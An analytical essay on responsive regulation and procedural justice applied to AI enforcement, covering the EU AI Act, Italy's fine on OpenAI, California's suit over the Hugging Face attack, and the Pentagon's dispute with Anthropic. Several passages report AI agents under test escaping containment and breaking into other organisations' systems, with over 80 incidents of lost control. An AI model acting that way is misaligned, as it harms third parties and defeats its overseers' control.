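In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should start gently and get tougher only when a company fails to respond. They drew a regulator's possible measures as a pyramid, with the gentlest and most frequently used at the bottom. The EU's AI Act, which sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, has rough equivalents of most of these measures.

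| Step | In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid | Nearest equivalent for AI models in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Informal talks and a voluntary code of practice |
| 2 | Warning letter | Formal request for information, then an evaluation of the model |
| 3 | Civil penalty | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| 4 | Criminal penalty | None |
| 5 | Suspension or loss of a licence | Order to restrict or withdraw the model |

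The regulator begins by explaining the rule and asking the company to fix the problem. If the company does so, the matter ends there. If it doesn't, the regulator moves up a step, and moves back down once the company cooperates. (The AI Act doesn't oblige the European Commission to follow this order.)

Persuasion is meant for managers who want to obey the law, penalties for those who weigh costs against benefits, and the loss of a licence for companies that can't or won't comply. A regulator rarely knows which kind it faces, but can find out with little effort by talking first. Ayres and Braithwaite also made a claim about procedural justice, as they expected companies to accept a penalty more readily if the regulator had already tried persuasion.

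Starting gently also saves staff time. The EU's unit for evaluating models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a hypothetical example, a unit of that size oversees 100 companies that have each broken a rule. For each company, talks take one month of one person's time, a formal investigation three more, and a penalty case another 24. If 70 companies fix the problem after the talks and 20 more during an investigation, the unit spends 100 + 90 + 240 = 430 person-months, or about a year. Penalty cases against all 100 would take 2,400 person-months, or more than five years.

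The approach has two weaknesses. Starting with a friendly talk is too risky if the first breach could be catastrophic. Companies must also believe that the regulator would use the penalty at the top of the pyramid, but one whose model runs inside thousands of other products may doubt that any government would order the model withdrawn.

### Evidence from nursing homes, farms and tax offices

Braithwaite and the sociologist Toni Makkai studied Australian nursing homes, which government inspectors checked against 31 standards. The wider project interviewed the managers of 410 homes. Their 1994 article, *Trust and Compliance*, reported that homes complied better at the next inspection, up to two years later, if their managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Fear of penalties was a poor predictor of compliance. Their 1996 analysis of the separate elements of procedural justice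 found weaker results, and process control had the clearest link with later compliance.

This is some of the best evidence on regulated organisations, because the outcome came from inspection records rather than managers' own reports. It is still correlational. A competent manager may both get on well with inspectors and improve the home, and inspectors may grade homes with friendly managers more generously.

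*Nurturing Regulatory Compliance* (Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, 2009) reports three surveys of individuals, on tax, social security and law enforcement. In all three, procedural justice was more strongly related to compliance among people who questioned the legitimacy of the law than among those who accepted it. One possible reason is that people who already accept a law will follow it however an official behaves. If the result carried over to companies, regulators would gain most from treating fairly the companies that question the law.

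Søren Winter and Peter May's 2001 study of Danish farmers' compliance with environmental rules is closer to business regulation, since complying cost the farmers money. They found that a sense of duty and the opinions of others influenced compliance about as much as calculations of cost and risk did, and that farmers' knowledge of the rules was also critical. The inspectors' style affected compliance differently than most earlier work had predicted, so a friendlier inspector may not always get better results.

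Tax research offers larger samples. In the late 1990s, the Australian Taxation Office told about 42,000 investors in tax-reduction schemes that they owed back taxes, and many refused to pay for years. Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 of these investors and linked their resistance to a feeling that the office had treated them unfairly. Most eventually settled, but only after the office offered better terms, so those terms may explain the settlements as well as fair process does.

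Michael Wenzel's 2002 survey of 2,040 Australians found that justice mattered more, and personal gain less, to taxpayers who identified strongly with their country, as Lind and Tyler's group-value model predicts. This is discouraging for regulators in Brussels, because an AI company based in San Francisco has little reason to care about its standing in the European Union beyond the effect on its business.

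A Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, published in 2011, suggests that willing compliance matters most where regulators rely on self-reported information. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers and banks reported independently, but substantial for income that people reported themselves. An AI regulator can read a company's published rules itself, but it depends much more on the company's honesty to learn what happened in an internal test.

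### How a company differs from a person

Tyler's theory only works if somebody feels fairly treated, and in a company it isn't obvious who that should be. In a nursing home, the manager who meets the inspector also directs the staff. At a large AI company, lawyers deal with the regulator, executives approve launches and engineers set up the tests, so a courteous letter to the legal department may not affect how an engineer decides to isolate a model from the internet.

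Employees also judge their employer's rules. In surveys of American workers published in 2005, Tyler and Steven Blader found that people followed company rules more when they thought the rules were legitimate and matched their own values, and that these views influenced them more than rewards and penalties did. A regulator's reputation may therefore matter most among staff who know about a problem and are deciding whether to report it. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened a confidential channel for them (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

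Goodwill is less likely to secure compliance when breaking a rule is much more profitable than following it. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Suppose a required safety test would delay a launch at a cost of €200 million, and managers see a 50 per cent chance of the maximum fine if they skip it. The expected fine is €150 million, so a company that considered only money would skip the test. Managers who accepted the rule might run the test anyway, and fair treatment could change the decision when the amounts are this close, but it probably wouldn't if the delay cost €2 billion.

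Managers who are willing to run the test may still skip it if they expect a rival to do so and launch first. Companies therefore have a practical interest in how the regulator treats their rivals, and may care more about its neutrality than about being treated with respect.

Unlike a driver facing a speed limit, an AI company can also lobby to weaken a rule, and it will often describe this as having a voice. If it succeeds, it will probably call the process fair, but that is little evidence that anyone else got a hearing. To address this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a place in the negotiations and access to the same information as the company.

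A randomised trial on the leading AI companies would be almost useless because there are so few of them. With 15 companies in each of two groups, a regulator would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about one standard deviation, which is more than five times the effect of the Queensland script on drivers' satisfaction. A trial on the many businesses that merely use AI would be far more practical. As 高 explains, the AI Act now requires a shop whose cameras read customers' facial expressions to tell them so. A national authority could send each such shop, at random, either a standard letter or one that explains the rule and invites a reply, then check which shops put up a notice.

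### Europe's gradual start

The EU moved slowly from persuasion towards sanctions. Providers' duties under the AI Act took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for another year. In the meantime, it offered a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts had drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants, so companies had a voice before the text was final.

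OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. Meta declined in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the large Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories. The chance to comment on the code evidently didn't persuade every company to sign it. The signatures aren't clear evidence of willing compliance, because the Commission had promised signatories less paperwork and some patience in the first year. Companies that didn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

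Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative" and says the requests show that the Office now expects providers to have prepared. Mätzler represents AI providers, who might have been expected to complain, so the favourable description carries some weight. The Act lets a provider respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it.

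The hardest enforcement case so far is about the scope of the EU's AI Act. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies, but it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

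That uncertainty is a problem for fair process, because a company can't follow a limit nobody has defined. The Commission could reduce the problem by publishing its reading of the Act and hearing objections before it decides on any penalty. It is also examining two rival companies over similar conduct, which will make any unequal treatment easier to spot.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy began near the top of the enforcement pyramid. In March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against ChatGPT without first hearing from OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. After talks with OpenAI, the Garante listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI's changes included giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data, and ChatGPT returned about four weeks after the order.

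The order got results quickly, but deterrence explains them better than procedural justice does, since OpenAI couldn't serve Italian users until it acted. OpenAI may also have thought the requests reasonable, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it did.

The second stage gave OpenAI a much fuller chance to reply. The Garante notified it of alleged violations in January 2024 and fined it €15 million that December. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

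The appeal shows that the system could correct a regulator's decision, which is one of Leventhal's tests of a fair procedure. But it took more than a year, and by then the 2023 order had changed the product. A company that cares about speed may therefore have more to fear from a four-week urgent order than from a large fine it can challenge in court.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

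The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had already published a report on the incident in August and promised more isolated test environments and better monitoring.

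OpenAI will be able to answer every allegation before a judge imposes any penalty, so the suit gives it plenty of voice. It is harder to tell whether the suit treats OpenAI with respect. The complaint calls the company's public statements "self-serving", but sharp language is normal in a lawsuit and executives probably expect it.

The penalties may matter less than the court orders. California wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. The state says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations very differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The state also wants profits returned and binding orders to stop the alleged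 practices.

OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to the complaint. OpenAI told state investigators about the others, and the state then used the number against the company. Other companies may conclude that saying less is safer. But if honesty protected companies from every penalty, they could break the rules and confess afterwards. One compromise is to reduce the penalty for companies that report an incident promptly and raise it for those that hide one.

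European officials also depend on companies' honesty. 高 reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

The best-documented case began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), which was in effect a refused user. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for the department but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

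The two sides exchanged emails and draft contract terms from December 2025. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic got formal notice of the supply chain risk label by email on 4 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

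Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first court, in California, temporarily blocked the measures in March. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes the court's finding that Anthropic had no notice or opportunity to respond.

In its final ruling in August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. Judge Rita Lin accepted that Anthropic knew the government objected to its contract terms. But the company had no chance to dispute the claim that it was a security risk, and it learned the factual basis for that claim only through the lawsuit.

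Thibaut and Walker understood voice as a way to give the decision-maker better information, and here a chance to reply could have improved the decision. The government's reasoning came from a single four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't access or alter a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model before approving it. In court, the government stopped defending its main technical claim.

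The government replied that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. Lin held that this would be enough only in an emergency and that the government hadn't shown one. It had even continued contract talks immediately after acting against the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic had received the reconsideration decision by 4 June, three months after the notice. As in the 1990 workload experiment, a hearing after the decision probably counts for less than one before it, especially with a company that has already lost contracts.

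The second court, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed. On 25 September, it upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected the free speech and due process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

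The judges also disagreed about motives, one of the four elements of fair treatment. The majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract.

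On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues, among other things, that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, since it has overturned similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November. The California ruling remained in force after the appeals court's decision, so two courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether much the same treatment was lawful.

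Anthropic refused the government's demand before the government punished it, so the dispute does not prove that unfair process causes resistance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree in good conscience. Skitka's research suggests that process has less influence on people with strong moral convictions, and the same may be true of a company whose leaders hold them. Advance notice might have corrected the memo's technical mistake without narrowing the disagreement over autonomous weapons.

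### A regulator's own neutrality

A company will also ask whether the government applies its rules evenly. Even treatment is hardest to show when the rules concern political bias, because the government has political aims of its own.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It bars agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas, and requires the models they buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into contracts and to collect documents such as the vendor's usage policy and a description of the model. The order also gives vendors a reasonable period to fix a breach before they must pay the costs of ending a contract, which is fairer than an immediate ban.

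The order is weakest on neutrality, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and gives no comparable example from the right. Agencies may still apply it evenly, but a company reading the text could reasonably expect more trouble over a left-wing slant than a right-wing one.

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, proposed general guidance for the AI market in a draft policy statement. Its premise is that companies present their AI models as accurate and objective, so a company may deceive consumers if it deliberately steers answers towards an undisclosed aim, ideological or otherwise. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's limits don't count as deception. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the disclosure must be prominent enough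 to change what users expect. A published document that few users read, such as a long set of model rules, might not qualify.

There is a good procedural argument for a disclosure rule. Users can't see how a company has trained its model, and the rule would let them choose with better information. It would also allow openly partisan models, such as Gab's conservative one, to stay on the market.

The FTC says training a model to avoid discriminatory answers could break federal law, Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. The agency also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require undisclosed changes to a model's answers, with Colorado's AI law as the main example. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, expects some companies to welcome the FTC's position as a defence against differing state rules (*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement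 on AI Accuracy*, 2026). Others could face liability in Colorado for discriminatory results and objections from the FTC to how they prevent those results. Clear disclosure might satisfy both authorities, but the FTC hasn't said what wording would be enough.

Critics object to the theory itself. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Techdirt's Keith Fentonmiller points out that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argue that government should not become the arbiter of truth. Arnold & Porter expect companies to argue that terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" are so vague that officials could object to almost any answer, and that choices about a model's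 output are protected speech. The FTC would probably reply that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial claims.

Vagueness is especially risky here because Americans of both parties see a political slant in most of the leading models. If nearly every company is open to a complaint, officials have to choose which ones to investigate, and companies may suspect that the choice is political. The one example of distortion that Arnold & Porter quote from the proposal is a model trained to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. The FTC could reassure companies by publishing matched cases, as a careful provider would for its own model. For instance, it could say that it would treat a company that secretly trains its model to exaggerate the risks of climate change the same as one that secretly trains its model to downplay them.

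The way the FTC made the proposal also invites doubt. Trump ordered the agency to issue the statement, and two commissioners approved it. The commission is designed to have five members, but Trump had dismissed both Democrats in March 2025. The public could comment until 31 July, but when the FTC invited comments, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said they would help shape a final policy that advances the president's goal of American dominance in AI. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) predicted that the agency would mostly ignore the comments.

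The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version as of early December 2026. If it does, publishing a reply to the main objections, with a list of what changed, would let companies check whether the agency considered them.
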